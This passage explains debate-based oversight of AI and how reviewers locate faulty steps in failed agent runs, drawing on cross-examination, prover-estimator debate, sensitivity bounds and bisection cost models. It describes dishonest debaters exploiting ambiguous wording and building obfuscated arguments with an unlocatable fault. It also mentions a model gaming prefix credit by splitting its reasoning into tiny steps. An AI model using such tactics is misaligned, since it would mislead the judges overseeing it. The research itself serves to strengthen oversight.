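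If the original count had been right, the defender could have given a correct count for every half. The challenger would have had to dispute a true claim each time, and the final check would have shown that the defender was right.

### Writing out the whole record

If the defender can write out every intermediate value, the debate does not need rounds of halving. The defender produces the full record, the challenger names one place where it sees a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) call this protocol *cross-examination* and present it alongside the halving one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

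In the retailer's case, the agent would hand over all sixteen steps and the challenger would name step 11. The analyst would see 8,000 orders go into the join and 9,200 rows come out. The analyst would need one step check, compared with four state checks in the original search. Unlike in a solo search, finding that step correct would settle the dispute in the defender's favour, since a capable challenger would have named a faulty step if there had been one.

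Halving is still useful when the record is too long to write down. A simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps has far more states than anyone could store, but 100 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step if the debaters can somehow work out the states in between. The judge also has to read the states the defender gives, so they must be short.

The disputed step can be a matter of judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a system that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, it states the probability that a person would find such a flaw. Suppose it gives a probability of 75% for one study and excludes it, and the challenger objects. Human raters then look at that study alone. If about three quarters of them find such a flaw, the defender wins.

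In the published protocol, the number of human judgements needed provably doesn't grow with the length of the work, as long as small errors in individual judgements can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. But the number can still be very large. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by at most one point, settling one dispute would take about 20 million human answers with the published constants. Those constants come from a proof and may be far from the best possible, so the theorem is better evidence of how the number of judgements scales than of how many would be needed.

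### Holding a debater to its claims

The defender has to settle its intermediate claims before it knows which one the challenger will attack. In the prime-number debate, the defender said that there were two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the count is right, but 5 is counted twice because the defender already included it among the primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the count is wrong. If the defender could choose the meaning afterwards, it could answer either attack.

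The servers' hashes prevent this in refereed delegation, because a server that later changed its state could no longer match the hash. Ordinary language has no equivalent safeguard, and Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters took advantage of its absence. In their trials, people debated tricky physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Judges were meant to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them.

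One of these arguments was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, the displacement stays the same. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was challenged.

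Barnes and colleagues responded with a version of cross-examination. The challenger questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the challenger attacks the inference that water spills. If different copies give different answers, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. In effect, the copies' answers replace the written record, because the debater can't revise them later.

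A developer can question an earlier copy of a language model by removing the later messages from its context. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggested, but hadn't tried, giving each human debater a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but give no success rate. They also worried that it would reward debaters for being unpredictable to their own copies, which could make training unstable.

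### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read to reach the right verdict whenever the debater on the correct side plays perfectly. The count includes bits from both the input and the debaters' statements.

They consider yes-or-no problems that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the circuit has s gates, the debate query complexity is at most log₂ s + 3. The proof is a cross-examination in which the defender claims that the circuit's output is 0 and the challenger claims that it is 1:

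1. The defender writes down a value for every gate.
2. The challenger writes the number of one gate, which takes log₂ s bits.
3. The judge reads that number, then the defender's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, which are three more bits.
4. The challenger wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the final one and the defender has given it the value 1. Otherwise the defender wins.

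If the true output is 0, the defender can write the true value of every gate. Each value then follows from the gate's inputs and the final value is 0, so the challenger has no error to point to.

Suppose the defender claims the circuit outputs 0, but the true output is 1. If the defender writes 1 at the final gate, it contradicts its own claim, and the challenger points there. If it writes 0, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, and the challenger names that gate. Such a gate must exist because the judge can read the circuit's inputs directly, so the defender can't change them, and if every gate followed from its inputs, the final value would be 1.

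For 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them are the gate's number, and they match the twenty answers in a binary search through a million steps. The first bit identifies which half of the numbered gates contains the error, the second which quarter, and so on. The challenger has already worked out these answers, so the judge only has to read them.

The challenger can win by finding any wrong gate, so the gates don't have to form a single line and an error doesn't have to persist. This also makes the test stricter than a search for the cause of a failure. If a defender makes two mistakes that cancel out, its answer is right, but the challenger can still win by pointing to either mistake. It would therefore be risky for an agent to defend its actual run, with its detours and repairs, and the agent would do better to present a clean argument for its result.

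Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a zoom-in through the circuit. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach an input bit that the judge can read. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the input bit. For a million gates in 1,000 levels, this takes up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination. But the debaters write much less than in cross-examination, because they never fill in the gates off the path they follow.

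### The lower bound and the largest class of problems

If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge has to read more than log₂ n bits in the worst case. The judge's possible queries form a decision tree like the one for solo searches, so k queries can reach at most 2ᵏ − 1 places. Those places must include every input bit, or the judge would ignore a bit that could change the answer. For a million input bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries. Choosing the places at random saves at most about three queries, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

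The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, if it gets a fixed hint for each input size and if both its memory and the hint's length grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, the same class without the hints, when an efficient judge reads the whole debate. In the new construction, the debaters hold that debate, and the defender then writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate. The challenger names one wrong gate, so the judge no longer has to read the whole debate or do the full calculation.

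The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows the number of queries to be any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the input length. They conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but their construction can require more. If the judge's original calculation takes n³ gates, for instance, it gives 63 queries for an input of that size.

### Bits are not minutes

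These theorems measure how much the judge reads, not how long a person has to think. Checking one AND gate takes almost no thought, while deciding whether a study has a serious flaw can take hours. A gate also has only two inputs, whereas an agent's step may depend on a long plan, several files and a remark from fifty steps earlier, all of which the judge would have to read to check it. The 23-bit figure therefore can't be converted into working time, but it does suggest that the number of places a judge must look can stay small as the work gets longer.

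The 2026 theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger finds any error in the record. In the 2023 paper, the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, but the result covers only work that a person could in principle have verified by reading the whole record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with actual language models as an open problem. They also leave open how many queries a judge needs when the debaters' abilities are limited. In that case, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument whose flaw its opponent can't efficiently find, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe as a major obstacle in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

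## What if nobody can tell which half holds the error?

A challenger can narrow a debate only if it can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making a long argument whose error neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but each individual step is almost certainly right. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

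The judge can't simply reject such arguments, because some honest ones look the same. In both cases the defender says a fault is unlikely, and the challenger claims there is one but can't locate it. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

### Building an argument with one unknown fault

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The defender picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is wrong. If A is true, the "if" claim is wrong. If A is false, "A" is wrong, while the "if" claim counts as true because its condition isn't met. A challenger who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

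The defender can support each of these claims with two more, built the same way from new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The judge would find nothing wrong with the splits, since each pair of claims implies the claim above it.

The method is looser in ordinary language. The defender picks a sub-claim that an honest debater might make and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the defender's answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the defender either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

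### The RSA-2048 illustration

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that the number has no prime factors. The debater picks a number X, then claims separately that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to keep picking out a false one.

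The example works best if both sides consider only possible factors up to the number's square root, where RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor. Otherwise the first choice is easy, because one factor lies below the square root and the other above it. With this limit, about 1,024 halvings would lead to a single candidate. The judge could test it with one division, but choosing the correct half every time amounts to factoring the number.

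Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater's argument is a proof that the test for primes works, which looks different from a list of ranges without factors. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than hidden factors. A failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof but not for the list, and judges might learn to disallow arguments like the list.

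### What happened in the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their debates about physics problems, which used human debaters. As far as they could tell, for every question they were studying, someone could build an obfuscated argument that looked honest. At each early branch point in their examples, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way they saw to find it was to look at every claim.

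The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written. The two sides' probabilities for a final claim differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. In a chain of 1,024 claims, if errors are independent, even 99.9% confidence in each claim leaves only a 36% chance that all are right.

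These debates show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than success rates, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the faults. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and that the recipe may not work for every claim. Irving replied that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for a dataset for studying the problem.

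### Why the logarithm disappears

Suppose an argument has n steps, one of them is wrong, and the challenger has to guess a half each time. Reaching the wrong step takes log₂ n correct guesses in a row, and the chance of that is

(1/2)^(log₂ n) = 1/n.

With 1,024 steps, the challenger must guess the correct half ten times in a row, so it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, the same as if it picked a step at random. If it keeps a list of the steps it has already tried, it needs about 512 attempts on average, the same as a reviewer who reads in order.

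Repeating the queries and combining the answers can correct for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, but not for one who is guessing, because guesses contain no information about where the error is. But even a modest ability to pick the right half makes a large difference. A challenger who is right 75% of the time at each choice reaches the error about once in 18 attempts.

Guessing also makes the judge's verdict unreliable. When a capable challenger names a step and the judge finds that step correct, the judge can conclude that the argument is sound. If the challenger is guessing, a judge who draws the same conclusion lets the dishonest defender win 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

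### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has the defender write out the full record. The challenger can examine every written step and predict how a person would judge it, so it doesn't have to guess which half contains the fault. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits both the debaters' work and the judge's.

This works only if the debaters can write a complete record that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may solve a problem with shortcuts learned in training, while a version people could follow might be too long to produce. Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 to justify it to a person. The full record would have about a million steps. If the challenger zooms in on one step, the defender writes only its own 1,000 steps and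 the 1,000 that justify that one, or 2,000 in total. But if the challenger can't tell which step to attack, the defender has to justify them all.

The post considers letting the challenger expose a defender who only pretends to know the answers. In the factoring example, the challenger could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the defender which ranges contain a factor. The challenger knows the answer, so it can prove a false reply wrong. The method requires the challenger to create a problem with a known solution that the defender can't distinguish from the real ones. The post gives examples where creating such a problem is computationally infeasible, so the method doesn't work in general.

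### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the fault

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the challenger of having to find the fault:

1. The *prover* splits its claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each is true, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right.
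4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover scores when it correctly says in which direction the estimator is wrong. It can also score if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with the estimator's probability from the previous round.

Suppose the prover makes four sub-claims and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can say, without contradiction, that the conclusion is false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks a sub-claim and says that 75% is too low, it has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so on average it gains nothing.

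A dishonest estimator can attack a true argument in the same way. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten true sub-claims. The estimator rates the conclusion false but gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Each of these sub-claim estimates is off by only ten percentage points, so the honest prover gains little by challenging one, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

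The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if the prover's argument is *stable*. This means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. In the example with ten sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each sub-claim can add up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

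Without stability, the protocol still discourages false arguments, but it also rejects true ones. Its protection against false arguments holds only on average over many questions. The proven bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim per split, so each split must contain few sub-claims. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which also defined stability differently.

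Barnes commented on the 2025 post that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct, aren't stable enough. They aren't stable enough under the corrected definition either, since their ρ equals their number of steps.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The challenger then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case the defender loses, or picks a sub-claim at random and continues with it.

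Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers can support it, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a paper the defender is wrong about, even without knowing which papers those are.

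If the defender instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority. The challenger might have to check all 50 to find it, and can therefore reject the argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. If the conclusion is false and the challenger chooses a sub-claim at random using the best probabilities, its chance of picking a false one is 1/ρ in the worst case. ρ is about 4 when 66 papers support the claim and exactly 50 when 50 papers do.

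If the debaters split the claim d times in succession, the chance of picking a false sub-claim every time is at least 1/ρᵈ. The number of debates needed therefore grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Checking everything would mean judging qᵈ final claims, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, the numbers are 64 and 970,299. (Sixty-four debates catch a false claim about 63% of the time, and about 190 are needed for 95%.)

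| Argument | q | ρ | d | ρᵈ | qᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the papers support each claim | 99 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 papers support each claim | 99 | 50 | 3 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| Chain of 1,024 necessary steps, split all at once | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The same chain, halved repeatedly | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. An honest defender can always win if it has a low-sensitivity argument and can answer the argument's sub-claims correctly.

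Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human judgements. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can ask for judgements but can't examine how people reach them.

### What this means for trajectories

A trajectory is as sensitive as possible when any wrong step ruins the result. If it is presented as one list of 1,024 steps, its ρ is 1,024, and the challenger would reject it under any reasonable limit. If it is halved repeatedly instead, ρ is only 2 at each split, so the protocol accepts the argument. But these values multiply to 1,024 over ten splits, so the protocol saves no work.

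The lower bound also applies to a solo reviewer, because Li and colleagues treat the judge and an honest challenger as a single checker. Deciding with at least 90% reliability whether a chain of 1,024 steps is sound takes at least 820 judgements of individual steps.

This is consistent with the ten queries of a binary search, because the bound counts judgements of single steps, while a state check covers everything that led up to that state. The retailer's analyst could rule out eight steps at once because the order table matched the ledger. Without a reference like the ledger, the analyst would have had to check individual steps, and the number of checks would no longer have grown logarithmically, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

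Reviewers of research agents are the most likely to face this problem. Suppose an agent reaches a conclusion through 64 plausible inferences, and a later experiment proves the conclusion wrong. If the reviewer can't judge the agent's interim beliefs, checking a midpoint won't show which half holds the error, so the reviewer has to go through the inferences one by one.

Sensitivity also determines how useful a spot check is. If a chain of 1,024 steps contains one fault, checking 100 random steps misses it about 90% of the time. In the example with 66 supporting papers, if the conclusion were false, checking ten at random would miss every false paper only about 4% of the time.

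### More checkpoints, redundancy and second derivations

The most direct remedy is to add states that someone can judge. Suppose a developer adds a reliable test after every 32 steps of a 1,024-step run, and errors persist once made. Five state checks then identify the stretch containing the fault, and at most 31 step checks find the faulty step. This takes at most 36 checks instead of 1,023, even though nobody can judge the states between the tests. For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, so that only the less precise claims need a debate.

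Redundancy can make the result depend less on any one judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that if a result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong, a judge can verify it with spot checks, without a second debater. If a false result requires at least 5% of the judgements to be wrong, 59 random checks will find a wrong one 95% of the time, however long the work is. When the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

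This protects against occasional slips, but it doesn't make a long chain robust. If three people judge each of 1,024 steps, two wrong judgements out of 3,072 still overturn the result if they are about the same step. A majority vote among three complete derivations of 1,024 steps each has the same weakness, since one wrong step in each of two derivations is enough. Spot checks become useful when the conclusion rests on many short lines of evidence, as in the example with the papers, and can be false only if many of them are.

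A second derivation is more useful for comparison. If two agents calculate the retailer's revenue separately and agree on the total after refunds but not on the revenue by region, the analyst should look at the later steps first. If both agents calculate enough of these intermediate figures, the search can go back to halving the remaining steps, as it does with two servers and a referee, though it will still miss any mistake that both agents make.

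Both remedies are weaker when the evidence has a common source. A flaw in a clinical trial would affect all three reports based on it, even though the reports may look like separate support for a conclusion. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but the corrected paper no longer includes the proof. They also left open whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.

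## When is halving the best use of a reviewer's time?

Even when a reviewer can judge every state, halving is the best method only if a state check is quick enough compared with a step check. If a state check takes s minutes and a step check takes c minutes, halving a trajectory of n steps takes about s × log₂ n + c minutes, where the final c is the time to read the step the search finds. Reading in order takes c(n + 1)/2 minutes on average if the error is equally likely to be at any step.

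In a failed run of 200 steps, at two minutes per step, finding the error by reading in order takes 201 minutes on average. Halving needs up to eight state checks, which brings the total to 82 minutes if each check takes 10 minutes, but 242 minutes if each takes 30. If s is the number of minutes per check, the two methods break even when 8s + 2 = 201. That makes s just under 25 minutes, about the time it takes to read twelve steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, the break-even point is about 100 minutes per check.

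Two minutes per step may be too high. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs and explained each choice. Runs averaging 33 steps took about 31 minutes each, and runs averaging 8 steps took about 14. At one minute per step, the break-even point for 200 steps falls to about 12 minutes.

### Halving first, then reading

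The reviewer can switch methods partway through a run. When m steps remain, one more state check takes s minutes and saves about m/4 step checks on average. If each step check takes c minutes, the state check is worth making as long as m is greater than 4s/c. If s is 10 and c is 2, the reviewer should halve until about 20 steps or fewer remain and then read those in order.

| Method, for 200 steps at two minutes each | s = 10 | s = 30 |
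|---|---|---|
| Read in order (average) | 201 minutes | 201 minutes |
| Halve down to one step | 82 minutes | 242 minutes |
| Halve, then read what is left (average) | 54 minutes | 111 minutes |

With 30-minute state checks, halving all the way is slower than reading, but two state checks followed by reading take just over half as long as reading alone. A single midpoint check saves time if it takes less than 100 minutes.

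### Checking a step that a model proposes

A language model can propose a faulty step, and the reviewer can test the proposal by checking the states on either side and then the step itself. If the earlier state is good and the later one is bad, the reviewer has found a crossing. The test takes 22 minutes when s is 10. If the proposal is wrong, the reviewer may still need the full 82-minute search, so testing it saves time only if the model is right more than about 27% of the time (22/82).

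The system in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) named the exact step in 52% of 102 failed coding runs. That accuracy would reduce the reviewer's average time to about 61 minutes. On the same runs, a model answering half queries was right only 11.8% of the time, too rarely for its answers to be worth testing. Both accuracy figures may be too high for everyday failures, because the study kept only runs that failed exactly one test.

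A reviewer needs to do more than agree that the proposed step looks wrong. Successful runs also contain mistakes, and Shen and colleagues found that judge models from different lineages chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases.

### When nobody knows whether the run failed

Halving requires the reviewer to know that a run failed, and checking random steps is a poor way to find out. If a run of n steps contains a single fault, k random checks find it with probability k/n. In a run of 200 steps, 20 checks at two minutes each take 40 minutes and find the fault 10% of the time. A ten-minute check of the end state always reveals the failure if the damage persists and the reviewer judges the state correctly.

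Random checks are still useful for finding forbidden acts that leave no trace in the end state, and for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes. If 6 of 200 steps drawn from many runs are wrong, the agent's error rate is about 3% per step, although this doesn't show that any particular run is free of errors.

Reviewers need to set aside separate time for detecting failed runs and for locating the error in each one. If a team has 50 runs and 10 of them failed, checking every end state takes 500 minutes, and locating the ten errors by halving takes up to 820 minutes. The time needed for detection grows with the number of runs, while the time needed to locate errors grows with the number of failures. A team that spends all its time locating errors will investigate only the failures that somebody happened to notice.

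### Choosing which states to check

If errors are more likely in some parts of a run than in others, the reviewer should split the remaining steps so that each side is about equally likely to contain the error, even if one side has more steps. *BISCEPTER* does this for version histories. It analyzes 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB, and finds that about half of the faulty commits were in the most recent 0.69% of the history. Its tool weights each commit by the number of past faulty commits that were the same distance from the newest commit, then tests the commit that divides the total weight most evenly. After four to seven tests, depending on the project, it returns to the ordinary midpoint, because too few past faulty commits were at the same distances as the remaining commits.

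In simulations on later bugs, this reduced the average number of tests from 17.1 to 12.7. One GCC bug took 10 tests instead of 18, but another, which had been in the code for seven years, far longer than most, took 21 instead of 17. The simulated searches covered very long histories, so a programmer who already knows of a recent working version would probably save less.

The savings are also smaller in a short trajectory. If the reviewer expects 60% of errors to fall in the first 50 of 200 steps, the first check should be at state 42 instead of state 100. But the entropy of this forecast is 7.2 bits, so no method can average fewer than 7.2 checks, compared with about 7.7 for plain halving. If 90% of errors fall in the first 20 steps, the minimum average drops to 5.1 checks.

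Evidence from the failure itself can help more than a general forecast. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (An, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scores each commit by how suspicious the code it changed is. Splitting the remaining commits so that each half holds about equal suspicion took fewer tests than ordinary bisection in 98% of cases. Even without scores, ignoring commits that never touched the code run by the failing test left 12.4% of the history on average. The same reduction would leave 25 steps of a 200-step trajectory, which would take five state checks to search instead of eight. Skipping steps this way is riskier with agents, though, because a step that changes no files can still mislead the agent about what to do next.

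When errors tend to come early, the reviewer can check states 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one is bad, then halve the last gap. This takes at most six checks if the error is in the first eight steps, but up to 15 if it is near step 150. Starting at state 16 and doubling from there is a safer choice:

| Position of the error | State checks, starting at state 16 |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–16 | 5 |
| Steps 17–32 | 6 |
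| Steps 33–64 | 8 |
| Steps 65–128 | 10 |
| Steps 129–200 | up to 11 |

Plain halving takes seven or eight checks wherever the error is, so doubling is worthwhile only if most errors fall in the first 32 steps or so.

Several reviewers can also work in parallel. Three reviewers who check states 50, 100 and 150 at the same time narrow the search from 200 steps to 50 in one round, and they need at most four rounds. If each state check takes ten minutes, they finish in 42 minutes instead of 82, but they make up to 12 state checks instead of 8. Parallel checks can also reveal a pattern of good, bad, good, which means that either the agent repaired an error or a reviewer made a mistake.

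### A complete protocol

1. Confirm the failure by checking the end state against the task as the user gave it. Check that the starting state is sound.
2. Choose the target, such as the origin of a particular defect or the point of no return. Write it as a yes-or-no question about a state, and use the same wording in every round.
3. For each state to be checked, collect the task description, the relevant files, the agent's notes and context at that point, and any test results.
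4. Check the state that divides the remaining probability most evenly. Record the answer and the reason for it.
5. If the answer is "don't know", try a nearby state. If no nearby state can be judged, keep the whole stretch under suspicion.
6. When 4s/c steps or fewer remain, read them in order.
7. Check the suspected step, given the state before it. If the step is correct, recheck the states around it using different evidence.
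8. Restore the state before the faulty step, correct only that step and let the agent continue several times. For comparison, run the same number of continuations without the correction.
9. If the corrected runs still fail, search one of them for a second fault, starting from the corrected step.

Some apparent failures are caused by flaws in the task. Wang and colleagues began with 500 candidate runs and removed 88 because the task description was ambiguous and another 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description didn't mention. A search through such a run could easily end at a step where the agent made a reasonable choice.

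Preparing the evidence also means hiding what the reviewer doesn't need. Tool outputs make up about three quarters of the text in Wang and colleagues' runs. Their system hides any output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception", but the model can reopen it. Without this step, accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. Human reviewers might benefit too, but they need a way to open hidden outputs because a silent error produces none of these words.

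An automated state check also needs a way to report "don't know". When a script is used with `git bisect`, an exit code of 0 means good, 125 means that the version can't be tested, and any other code from 1 to 127 means bad. If the script reports "bad" whenever a program fails to start, the search can move to the wrong half.

A colleague may reasonably disagree about the suspected step. When three experts marked faulty steps for In and colleagues, 56% of the steps marked by at least one expert were marked by only one, and just 16% were marked by all three. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to different ideas of how the agent should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect it to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Reviewers should therefore write down what the agent should have done instead, which also gives them the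 correction to test.

### Was it the repair or luck?

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the reviewer found the cause, because the agent may act differently each time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. When they restarted from the beginning, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even at the model's least random setting. When they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, it recurred 81% of the time. About one in five of these continuations therefore avoided the recorded failure without any repair, though they may have failed in some other way.

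Changing one suspicious step and leaving the earlier steps unchanged repaired 20.2% of the failures in a single attempt. The best method that restarted the whole run repaired 6.9% in up to three attempts. This supports making repairs at a specific step, but about 80% of the failures remained. In those cases, the chosen step may have been wrong, the correction may have been poor, or the run may have had a second fault.

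Human corrections did much better when Wang and colleagues checked their own labels. The annotators corrected the marked step in 30 runs, and the agent then succeeded in all 30. These runs had only one failing test each, so they were probably easier to repair. Continuing the same runs without the correction would show how much of this success was due to luck.

A reviewer should run several continuations after each correction. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time without a correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence, but three in a row would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. *DoVer* (2025), which also tests suspected steps by editing them and replaying the run, measures the agent's progress as well as its final success. A progress score can show that a correction helped even if the run still fails because of a second fault.

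### What a located step is worth as a training label

When a search ends at the first error, the reviewer can label the steps before it acceptable and that step wrong, but the later steps remain unjudged. In the retailer's run, steps 1 to 10 are acceptable, step 11 is wrong, and steps 12 to 16 are unjudged because they may include good work on bad data. "Acceptable" is a weaker label than "correct" because the state can be good even after a detour or a mistake that the agent repaired.

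*ROSS* (2026) uses step labels to decide which parts of an agent's run to train on. A confirmed error keeps its label even if the agent later succeeds, while a reasonable attempt that finds nothing remains usable. If the agent left out a necessary action, the reviewer records an omission, but there is no text to exclude from training.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether knowing where the first error occurs improves training on mathematics problems. In the standard method used for comparison, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and failed attempts less likely, including any correct steps in the failed attempts.

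*Verifiable prefix policy optimization* (VPPO) gives a failed attempt partial credit for the steps before its first error. A process reward model scores each step, and the first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The text before that step receives a credit of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct attempt, and the rest receives 0. The method then subtracts the average credit of all attempts at the same problem.

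Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the correct prefix makes up 34% of each failed attempt, the average Liu and colleagues found in a sample of 3,000. The average credit is about 0.38. Text in the correct attempts scores +0.62, text in the correct prefixes scores +0.12, and text from the first error onwards scores −0.38. Without prefix credit, all text in a failed attempt would score −0.25. VPPO therefore penalizes the later steps instead of leaving them unjudged, so it mainly tests the value of accepting the prefix.

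The table shows the average accuracy of three models on eight mathematics benchmarks. The standard method also divides scores by their spread within the group. VPPO doesn't, so the fairest comparison is with a version of the standard method without this division.

| Model | Standard method | Standard, without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
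| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

By this comparison, VPPO gained between 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points. It also averaged higher than two earlier methods that turn step scores into a single reward for the whole attempt. The gains are consistent but small, and all three models belong to the same family.

Liu and colleagues also report that on 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct prefix. However, they ran 32 continuations from every prefix, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts. Some of those successes may have come just from trying more often.

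Rewarding the whole prefix taught the model to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first error. In one example, it took 26 steps to solve an algebra problem that a model trained with the final version solved in four. Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving no credit for the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the question. On the smallest base model, this also raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

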